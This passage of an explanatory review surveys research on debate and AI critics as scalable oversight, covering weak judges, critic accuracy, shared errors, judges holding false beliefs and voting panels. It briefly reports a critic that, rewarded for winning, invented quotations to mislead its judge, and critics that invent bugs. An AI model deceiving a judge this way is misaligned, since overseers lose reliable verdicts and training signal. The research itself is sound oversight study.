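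The developer could delete the answers that the judge rejects instead of reversing them. With either judge, that would leave 14 wrong answers, about 1.5 percent of the remaining set. But it would also remove 19 or 38 right answers, depending on the judge. If the critic tends to flag difficult questions, deleting answers would also introduce a selection error by leaving too few of those questions in the set.

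The same arithmetic applies to debate training, where the judge's verdict on a new answer takes the place of a corrected label.

### When a critic improves the judge's verdicts

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal tested when a critic makes a weak judge more accurate. A strong model answered a question, and the same model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed with the answer and why. The critic could agree, so the setup did not pressure it to invent a fault. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right.

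The researchers chose tasks that a program can mark: 976 competitive programming problems from a set called CodeContests+, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from examples and must reproduce a hidden grid exactly. In a June 2026 update to their post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they added more than 700 olympiad-style mathematics problems. They compared four conditions:

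- **Debate:** the judge sees the answer, the critic's opening message and further speeches from both sides.
- **Opening only:** the judge sees the answer and the critic's opening message.
- **Consultancy:** the judge sees the answer and the proposer's defence of it.
- **Answer alone:** the judge sees the answer and no argument.

Their score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. Plain accuracy can overstate the performance of a judge that approves every answer. If 61 percent of the answers are right, such a judge is 61 percent accurate, but its macro-F1 is 0.38.

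| Task | Debater and judge | Debate | Opening only | Consultancy | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
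| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. It made no reliable difference for gpt-oss on code or for the smaller Qwen pair on either task, although the two code experiments could have missed a gain of less than three to five points.

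Debate looks less impressive when compared with the last column. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 with no argument. Debate led consultancy there because the one-sided defence lowered the judge's score. The smallest Qwen judge did worse on mathematics after a full debate than when it saw only the answer. Debate scored higher than both consultancy and the unaided judge in five rows, but its lead over the unaided judge was only five points for the larger Qwen pair on mathematics and 0.2 points for gpt-oss on code.

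On code and logic, most of the improvement came from catching wrong answers. In the three pairs that benefited, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often with debate than with consultancy, and rejected right answers about equally often with both. Catching wrong answers is the more useful improvement for training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

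Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening message. In the same three pairs, judges who saw the full debate and judges who saw only the opening reached the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time. More argument from the proposer's side didn't substitute for a critic. When two Qwen judges heard a second consultant on the code problems, one did no better and the other did worse.

Some of the measured gains depend on how the experiment was set up. The researchers prompted the code judges to be sceptical of the proposer's defence. When they removed those instructions, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge did better in consultancy, and debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. A commenter on the post argued that macro-F1 may favour debate because it gives higher scores to judges who divide their verdicts more evenly. The researchers responded with plain accuracy figures, which showed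 the same pattern with smaller gains: about 11 points for both logic pairs, 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair on code, and 5.0 and 2.5 for the two pairs that improved on mathematics.

The same commenter objected that a critic that can agree with the proposer is helping to grade the answer rather than debating it. The results do show what a judge can gain from a critic that tries to be right. But a critic rewarded for winning may learn to mislead the judge, as one did in Kenton and colleagues' experiments by inventing quotations from the solution.

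### How able the judge has to be

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal explain the pattern by comparing the critic's accuracy with that of the judge when the judge sees only the answer. On code and logic, the critic was clearly more accurate in the three pairs that benefited from debate, and about as accurate as the judge in the other two. In every pair, the strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

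A further test supports this explanation. The researchers kept the code debates of the larger Qwen pair but replaced the 35-billion-parameter judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that had written the arguments. The judge's score on the answer alone rose from 0.661 to 0.801, while its score with debate barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. In all three pairs that benefited, judges who saw the critic's message scored within three points of the critic. A critic can therefore raise a judge's score roughly to its own, but there is no sign that argument raises it further.

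Judges also need a minimum level of ability, below which they stop checking what the critic tells them. The researchers reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had done its own working. Among the cases it got right, the gpt-oss judge did so in 82 percent of consultancies, but in only 31 percent of debates and 16 percent of cases where it saw only the critic's opening. The figures for the smallest Qwen judge were 67, 53 and 25 percent. The other three judges did their own working in at least 88 percent of cases in all three conditions.

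The researchers name the pairs above and below this minimum but give no numerical cut-off. On the programming problems, the judge that benefited could solve 65 percent unaided, while the two that didn't could solve 59 and 52 percent. But Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5 percent of the logic puzzles and still benefited a great deal, so a developer can't apply a cut-off from one kind of task to another. With only five pairs on code and logic, it's also impossible to separate the effect of a critic's lack of advantage from that of a judge's failure to check, because both occurred in the same two pairs.

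Earlier results, which Elasky and Nakasako published in February 2026, were worse. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and judges did at least as well when they saw only the debaters' answers. When both debaters were wrong, the judges tended to endorse whichever argument sounded plausible. In the later experiments, only one side proposes an answer, and the critic can say it is wrong without defending an alternative.

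### Objections that a judge can check

One programming example in the first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* shows how a specific objection can help a judge. The program had to build a tree, a branching network of n points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected a request only if s was smaller than n. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs, found no fault and approved the program. The critic gave the correct minimum and pointed out that the program would wrongly accept a total of 3 for three points, where the minimum is 5. The judge then derived the minimum itself, traced that input and rejected the program.

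In the other example, the program gave the right result for every input except zero, and the critic correctly said so. The judge drew up a table of checks, but in the row for zero it described a special case that the program did not contain, and it rejected the objection with high confidence. This objection was as specific and as easy to check as the one about the tree, so a well-made objection is not enough if the judge does not check it against the actual program.

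Judges who accept the critic's claims without checking them will also uphold false alarms. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Critics are more often wrong on hard questions, so part of that drop would probably have happened anyway. The drop still suggests that a judge might well uphold more than 38 percent of false flags, the point at which the drug-safety review stops helping.

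A valid objection can lead a judge to the wrong verdict. In pilot debates on mathematics, the Palaestra Research team found models reaching correct final answers through steps that made no sense, even on olympiad problems published only months earlier. A critic can prove that such a step is wrong, but a judge who then concludes that the answer is also wrong will replace a correct label with an incorrect one. The team now recommends grading each part of a solution separately.

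A critic that detects an error in a solution but can't locate it gives the judge nothing to check. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains five groups of data for testing detection and location separately. Experts either confirmed each solution or marked its errors. The tasks cover medicine, science, mathematics, Python code and a group of expert topics that includes law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language with strict grammar. Each model had to say whether a solution was flawed and, if so, describe the flaw. Another model then decided whether the description matched the expert's.

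The table gives the best model's score, with the expert baseline in brackets. The F1 scores treat correct solutions as the positive class, and the percentages cover only flawed items.

| Material | Items tested | Telling correct from flawed (F1) | Describing the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult medical exam questions | 222 | 0.94 (0.55) | 80% (34%) |
| Graduate-level science | 382 | 0.80 | 69% (79%*) |
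| Problems that apply theorems | 190 | 0.87 | 87% (91%*) |
| Python programs | 633 | 0.98 (0.98) | |
| Arguments about Python programs | 929 | 0.97 (0.89) | 77% (60%) |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict for a wrong reason | 294 | | 40% (26%) |
| Law, sentence by sentence | 396 | 0.90 (0.91) | 82% (59%) |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 1,047 | 0.90 (0.92) | 87% (87%) |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 1,813 | 0.94 (0.94) | 82% (85%) |

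\* For these two baselines, a model called o3 described the flaw after seeing the correct solution as well.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably score higher. The experts are not a very strong standard either. The medical baseline comes from one clinician, while several clinicians together produced the reference answers.

Models were worst at faulting arguments that reached the right verdict for a wrong reason. The best model described the flaw in these arguments 40 percent of the time. The human experts often disagreed about them too. Models that were similarly good at detecting flaws were also not always similarly good at describing them. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling whether a solution was flawed, but worse at describing the flaw.

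In the science baseline, o3 described the flaw 79 percent of the time when it had the correct solution, ten percentage points more often than the best model without one. Recchia and colleagues conclude that models miss some errors that they can find when they have correct information. A critic reviewing the pharmacists' answers would therefore probably do better with an up-to-date reference on drug interactions than with its memory alone.

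### OpenAI's critics and the "flawless" answers

OpenAI had already used critics to look for errors in real training data. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then rated several critiques of each altered program, and the researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it.

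CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors paid to review code, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each program. For errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63 percent of the time.

The researchers then applied the critic to a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers contained no code, so the critic had not trained on anything like them. Whenever it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the help of the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers.

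The critic evidently found faults that people had overlooked, but the comparison doesn't show exactly how many, because the reviewers had no known correct answer to consult and a convincing critique may have led some of them to lower a fair rating. The other 76 percent of reports led to no substantial change. That figure is a rough upper limit on the rate of false alarms, since some of those reports must have described real but minor faults. McAleese and colleagues found that the critic invented bugs and raised trivial complaints about code much more often than human reviewers did, at a rate they call "still quite high".

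They also found that critics that listed more problems caught more real bugs but invented more false ones. They didn't know which balance between the two would produce the best training data, though a developer can choose one. Contractors working with the critic's comments did better on this trade-off than the critic alone, mostly by deleting comments they didn't believe. These contractors had the same role as the judge in the drug-safety example.

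The study did not train a model on the corrected ratings. The results of doing so might be disappointing because, as McAleese and colleagues note, critics may remove some human biases but introduce consistent ones of their own. A review that corrected forty scattered errors and added twenty of a single type would lower the error rate but could still make the trained model worse, because models filter out scattered errors far better than consistent ones.

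Lang et al. and Kenton et al. have since trained models on verdicts reached with the help of debate, and both found some improvement in accuracy. The finding that a single critique helps as much as a full debate supports OpenAI's simpler design, at least for labelling.

Debates have also exposed errors in researchers' own test data. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes debates on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, in which some arguments pointed to mismatches between the task descriptions and the tests that marked the answers. The researchers built a corrected version, and they abandoned two other data sets, APPS and OMNI-Math, because of poor answer keys. When an answer key is wrong, experimenters count a correct objection as a false alarm, so they can underestimate a good critic.

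### When the critic and the judge make the same mistakes

A critic is useful only where it is right and the judge would otherwise be wrong. If their errors coincide, neither a second opinion nor a tenth will help. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, give the standard formula for this limit. If K judges each err with probability ε, and the average correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, then the variance of the share of judges who are wrong is

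(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

When the variance is small, about the same share of judges is wrong on every item and the majority is nearly always right, but when it is large, most judges are wrong together on some items. With ε at 10 percent and independent errors, the variance is 0.03 for three judges and 0.01 for nine. If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.5, the variance is 0.06 for three judges and 0.05 for nine, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.045.

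A simple case shows the error rate of a vote, which the formula doesn't give directly. Suppose three judges all give the same answer on a random half of the items, as if one of them had answered for all three, and judge independently on the rest. The correlation between their errors is then 0.5. Their majority is wrong 6.4 percent of the time, compared with 2.8 percent if they were independent on every item. Even with an unlimited number of such judges, the majority would be wrong on 5 percent of items.

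Actual models can be more alike than this. Laddha and colleagues tested how well small models judge whether answers to reasoning questions are correct. The best single judge was right 89.55 percent of the time, and the best three-judge vote was right 89.61 percent of the time. If the three judges had erred independently, their vote would have been right about 97 percent of the time. The researchers' program for comparing answers with the key may have made some mistakes, which would look like errors shared by all the judges.

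*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether two kinds of judge make the same errors. One was Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning. The others were three language models from different companies that reason before they answer. On 84 of Jev's most confident mistakes, twelve from each of seven sets of human ratings, the language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96.0 percent of the time. If the errors were independent, the expected figure would be 50.3 percent, allowing for how often the language models gave that answer on similar items. For a second model of Jev's kind, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 percent.

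Some of these answers may have been right, because most of the confident errors fell on items where the human raters had disagreed, which makes the official label doubtful. But when the researchers looked at all of Jev's errors instead of only the most confident, the language models still repeated them more often than expected by chance on all seven sets. Rao and Callison-Burch also cite Kim and colleagues (2025), who compared more than 350 models and found that larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

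Checking only the labels on which models disagree or have low confidence saves effort, but it is risky because it misses errors that every model makes with high confidence.

Shared errors can also turn a helpful review into a harmful one. Suppose all fifty wrong answers in the drug-safety set come from the outdated interaction list, and the critic learned the same list. The critic flags none of them but still flags 95 right answers, and the judge upholds 19 of those flags. The number of wrong answers rises from 50 to 69. The developer sees only that the critic raised 95 objections and the judge accepted a fifth of them, so the review looks careful.

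Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal paired each critic with a judge from the same model family. A commenter on their post suggested that such a critic might miss the same errors as the judge. The researchers thought this likely and promised to test mixed families. Choosing a critic from another company may help, but measurements by Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that most shared errors would remain. Giving the critic evidence that the labellers lacked, such as a current interaction database, seems more promising.

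### The mistakes that remain

Each review also changes the mix of errors that remain. Suppose 40 of the 50 wrong answers are slips and 10 come from the outdated list, and a review catches 90 percent of the slips but only 10 percent of the errors from the list, with no false alarms. It removes 37 of the 50 errors, or 74 percent. Of the 13 that remain, 9 come from the list. A second review of the same kind would catch about a third of those 13, so a developer who expected it to remove another 74 percent would be badly overconfident.

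Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that training a model on reviewers' approval also leaves the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. They add that these mistakes could become harder to spot as training continues, because the model, unlike a fixed dataset, keeps producing new work.

They give further reasons to expect that people will overlook errors in AI-written research. Some errors will be unlike the ones humans make. For instance, a research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. Agents also produce work faster than people can read it, and reviewers under pressure miss more errors.

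Shared errors matter most when someone combines many results into one conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each support the claim that a new model is safe. If each paper has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong could be as high as 10 percent. A critic who reviews each paper honestly might find no mistake in any of them, because the mistake is in counting them as ten separate pieces of evidence.

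Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate can handle papers that share an assumption, because most forms assume that the answers to smaller questions combine in a simple way. A critic could point out the shared assumption, but the judge would then have to estimate how much it weakens the case. Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to disagree about such estimates.

Bowkis and colleagues support their argument with examples but don't measure how quickly hidden errors accumulate. They acknowledge that science has often recovered from errors that reviewers missed, because later experiments exposed them. The pharmacists' outdated list might be discovered in the same way, once hospital staff notice patients reacting badly to a combination that the model labeled safe. But they think such a correction could come too late for research on whether a powerful AI system is safe to release.

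## Judges who start from a false belief

Suppose a pharmacist who learned the outdated interaction list judges a debate about a combination the list gets wrong. If the critic changes the pharmacist's mind, training rewards the right answer. Otherwise, it moves the model towards the list's wrong answer, however good the critic's argument was.

Debate has to make mistaken judges right more than half the time before their verdicts are useful as training data, so making them more accurate may not be enough. If a fraction a of the verdicts on a yes-or-no question is right, the right answer gets on average 2a − 1 more reward than the wrong one. That difference is 0.2 if 60 percent of verdicts are right, but −0.2 if only 40 percent are, in which case training teaches the wrong answer.

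### Trials in which the judge could not read the text

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues ran early trials with human judges, using debates of one or two turns about the long passages in QuALITY. These debates did not make judges more accurate, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues' review of the work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

Later trials had better results when they let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that judges did better with debate than with consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI models argue about science-fiction stories. For each speech, the model wrote 16 drafts and the program kept the one it rated most persuasive. Human judges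 reached up to 88 percent accuracy with debate, whether or not they could question the debaters. When the researchers discarded verdicts with less than 75 percent confidence, 65 percent of the questions remained, and 94 percent of those verdicts were right. In consultancy, by contrast, stronger models made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often.

A judge who hasn't read a story has no reason to favour either answer, so the arguments only have to supply information. If the judge starts with a false belief, the arguments also have to overcome it. Suppose the evidence in a debate is four times as likely to appear if the right answer is true as it is if the wrong answer is true. A judge who starts undecided should end up 80 percent confident in the right answer. A judge who starts 90 percent confident in the wrong answer should end up only 31 percent confident in the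 right one, and should change sides only if that ratio is more than nine instead of four.

That judge weighs the evidence correctly but starts from a false belief. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs, makes that belief even harder to correct. If this bias leads the same judge to treat the evidence as only twice as likely under the right answer as under the wrong one, the judge's confidence in the right answer ends at 18 percent.

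*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with letting an AI judge answer directly. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate helped little when no text was hidden from the judge, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

### The 2026 trial with 507 people

Carro and colleagues designed a trial around judges with false beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well. For each one, they wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten pairs of more specific statements. For example, one general pair is about whether anyone has developed supersonic aircraft. A specific pair on the same topic is about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Someone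 who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will tend to choose the statement about research.

A session with a single judge had four steps:

1. The participant chose between the two general statements. The researchers used this choice to classify participants as having a true or a false belief, and kept the two groups roughly equal in size.
2. The participant chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
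3. The participant read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the specific statements in three turns of up to 100 words. In consultancy, the participant instead questioned one copy that defended one statement.
4. The participant chose again and gave a new confidence rating.

The rules forbade looking anything up, and each person judged only one debate. The debaters didn't know what the judge believed. In another condition, the last step asked a different specific question on the same topic, to test whether a correction carries over.

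| Condition | Belief about the topic | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | True | 41 | 73.2% | 70.7% |
| Debate, then a related question | False | 48 | 31.3% | 47.9% |
| Debate, then a related question | All | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
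| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The only statistically significant change in accuracy was the overall rise after debate, from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. It came from 23 people who changed their answers, 19 to the right one and 4 to the wrong one. Consultancy changed more people's answers, 34 out of 80, but 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. It still raised average confidence from 57 to 73, more than debate did.

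Judges with a false belief gained 24 percentage points from debate, while those with a true belief gained 9. The first group gained more because more of its members began with the wrong specific answer. Debate corrected about a third of the wrong judges in each group, 13 of 36 with a false belief (36 percent) and 6 of 18 with a true belief (33 percent). These results don't suggest that debate is especially good at correcting people with false beliefs.

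Training on the verdicts of judges with a false belief would still do harm after the debate, because those verdicts would favour the wrong answer by about 0.1, down from 0.6 before it. The verdicts of both groups together favour the right answer by 0.15. If accuracy within each group stayed the same, they would favour the wrong answer once nearly four in five judges held the false belief. The proportion could easily be higher than that in a profession that learned from one outdated list.

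The trial has several weaknesses. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve, and the groups were too small for the final scores of 57.6 and 48.8 percent to show a reliable difference. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them. Each question depends on a single fact, whereas developers most need help with long chains of reasoning. The evidence that corrections carry over to related questions is weak, because the 95 percent confidence interval around the 57.6 percent score runs from 49 to 67 percent.

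More confident verdicts were more often right. Among people who had judged a debate, including those in group conditions, keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 raised accuracy from 61 to 75 percent. But this left only 28 percent of the verdicts, and those probably included too few on hard questions.

### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight AI judges. The judges answered freely in one test, and in another a system prompt (standing instructions given before the task) assigned them a general belief. The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after debate.

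| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4 | 16.7 → 5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 6.1 → 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 3.5 → 20.2 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 | 17.7 → 26.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 13.1 → 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4 → 62.8 | 25.2 → 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2 → 58.6 | 44.7 → 13.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 → 47.5 | 11.3 → 17.5 |

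When judges had no assigned belief, the only statistically significant changes in accuracy after debate were GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline. When judges started from a false belief, debate made five more accurate and three less accurate, and all eight were still wrong most of the time. GPT-5.2, which gained the most from debate when it had no assigned belief, was among the three that got worse.

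Consultancy moved Claude Sonnet 4 in the opposite direction from debate. Judges with a false belief improved from 11 to 21 percent, but those with a true belief fell from 92 to 75 percent. The model seems to have deferred to the only speaker.

The small models' losses came mainly from the order of the arguments. Each debate appeared in both orders. When assigned no belief, Llama was right 83 percent of the time if the argument for the true statement came first, and 42 percent if it came second. Gemma was right 68 and 27 percent of the time, respectively. Claude Sonnet 4 had no such bias.

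The tests with false beliefs are a poor guide to how a genuinely mistaken AI judge would behave. The larger models can usually give the right answer, but they were instructed to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. As Carro and colleagues acknowledge, these instructions may conflict, so a judge that stays wrong may just be playing its assigned role.

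The researchers also tried to change beliefs without instructions, by keeping a small model's internal activity close to that of a character likely to hold the false belief, such as someone with a lifelong fear of flying. On its own, this method led Llama to the false answer only 34 percent of the time and Qwen 37 percent, and it made Gemma less accurate even when the character was well informed. None of the judges acquired a false belief the way a judge trained on the pharmacists' answers would, through training on wrong labels.

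### Strong opinions about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. From 650 candidates they selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources argued for three rounds about whether a claim was true, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, one copy defended a randomly assigned side. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies on claims drawn from a set of 121 that experts had compared with journal articles.

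| Judges | Right before and after debate | Right before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The paper's abstract reports improvements of 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, which are debate's lead over consultancy. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its lead was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. Its lead among sceptical judges was not statistically significant.

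The sceptical judges began almost as accurate about individual claims as the mainstream judges. Someone can correctly believe that masks work and still reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Judges whose first answer was wrong are therefore a better test of whether debate corrects false beliefs, and debate corrected about 45 percent of them. It corrected 62 percent of those whose initial confidence was below 40 percent, but only 33 percent of those whose initial confidence was above 70 percent.

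A truthful consultant corrected mistaken judges more often than debate did, but a dishonest one misled judges far more often. When the consultant was right, 75 percent of judges who started with the wrong answer changed it. When the consultant was wrong, 51 percent of judges who started with the right answer gave it up, compared with about 15 percent in debate.

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the debates while playing the human participants, using details such as their age, politics and views on COVID-19. These AI judges were right up to 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for the people. They agreed with the people's verdicts only 66 percent of the time, so although they may be better judges, they don't faithfully imitate people who are wrong. The models to which Carro and colleagues gave beliefs did much worse, perhaps because those beliefs overrode more of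 the models' knowledge.

### When the judge trusts the AI too much

A judge may also have a mistaken belief about the AI system. For instance, the judge may trust an answer because the system is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The model's first answers were right 75 percent of the time.

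In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four hard questions about law, medicine and Lojban, and could consult GPT-3.5. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers, in effect a one-turn debate. On their own, participants were right 55 percent of the time. After talking to the model, they were right 69 percent of the time, or 73 percent if they had read both arguments. The model alone scored 75 percent, so people would have done at least as well by always accepting its first answer.

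Reading both arguments helped when the model's first answer was wrong. It made people defer less to the model. A conversation with the model multiplied the odds they gave to its answer by about three on average, compared with five for people who had not read the arguments. The researchers also examined 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model's first answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from several replies. In another 20, the model switched to the right answer. People will find it harder to catch a stronger model that is consistently wrong.

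The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4 and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions to investigate that GPT-4 had written. This guidance didn't help. Those who received it were right 73 percent of the time, and the others 74 percent. Experts judged only about 40 percent of the suggested questions likely to help a non-expert.

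Doing research made both groups more confident in the model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. This happened even though the second wave of participants could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people treated support for any of the model's claims as support for its conclusion. For example, a wrong answer about a drug may contain nine true statements and one false one, and a reader who confirms several of the true ones will be reassured. Ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI answer were right 73 percent of the time, and two of them scored higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment.

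Deferring to a model can also look like good judgment. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a model answered factual questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations and found that they averaged 4.5 human turns when the final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model can answer every question the person can.

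### Why the trials reach different conclusions

Debate beat consultancy by ten points among Rahman and colleagues' judges, but Recchia and colleagues found no overall benefit from either of their methods. The results differ partly because Recchia and colleagues tested one-turn arguments and research guidance, not a full debate. How often the single adviser is right also matters. A judge who always agreed with the adviser would have been right about half the time in the trials by Rahman and Carro, but 75 percent of the time in Recchia and colleagues' experiments.

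Rahman and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Their judges were right 84 percent of the time when the consultant was right and 37 percent of the time when it was wrong. If the consultant had been right 75 percent of the time and the judges had reacted in the same way, the judges would have been right about 72 percent of the time, slightly more than the 70 percent they achieved with debate.

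For training, however, overall accuracy matters less than how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones. In consultancy, Rahman and colleagues' judges accepted the consultant's position 84 percent of the time when it was right and 63 percent when it was wrong, a difference of 21 points. In debate, the right side won 70 percent of the time and the wrong side 30 percent, a difference of 40 points. Debate therefore gives a training signal almost twice as strong, even where consultancy would produce more accurate verdicts.

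That advantage may shrink in the proposer-and-critic version of debate. In Rahman's and Carro's trials, the experimenters assigned both sides, so the judge couldn't tell which answer the model preferred. A judge who hears a proposer and a critic knows which answer is the proposer's and, as training succeeds, will come to expect that answer to be right. Recchia and colleagues warn that guessing what a capable model would claim can bias a judge before any argument begins.

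### Panels of judges

A developer can ask several judges in case one is mistaken. Carro and colleagues tested voting by forming 72 artificial groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The majority was right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent afterwards. When the researchers weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, the groups were right 45.8 percent of the time before the debate and 65.3 percent afterwards. Both gains are statistically significant.

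Voting cannot make a group accurate when most of its members are wrong. In the artificial groups where most members held a false belief, the debate raised accuracy from 19 percent to 42 percent with simple voting and 44 percent with weighted voting, still below the 50 percent expected from a coin flip.

Discussion after the debate did not significantly improve accuracy. When small groups of people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. People who discussed the debate with two AI models improved from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which was not statistically significant.

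Discussion among AI judges could make them less accurate. The researchers formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and assigned a true belief to some copies and a false one to others. When a panel had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent during the discussion. It fell the most, from 93 to 82 percent, in panels where most judges had a true belief.

These judges tended to give in to the majority. In panels free to disagree, 25 percent of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8 percent of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54 and 5 percent. Minority judges who started with the right answer abandoned it more often than those who started with a wrong answer corrected it, although the difference was not statistically significant in panels of three.

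Panels with different models and different assigned personalities did better. With seven judges, discussion raised their accuracy from 58 to 64 percent but lowered the accuracy of identical-model panels from 51 to 48 percent. In the mixed panels, judges with a false belief were more likely than the others to give in. The experiment can't separate the effect of using different models from the effect of assigning different personalities, and it did not test voting in mixed panels. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not reliably improve results.

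Weighting votes by confidence is also risky for panels of AI judges. Human judges who were more confident after a debate were more often right. But AI judges that were assigned a false belief were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so this weighting would give their errors more weight.

### Juries and debaters who look for weak points

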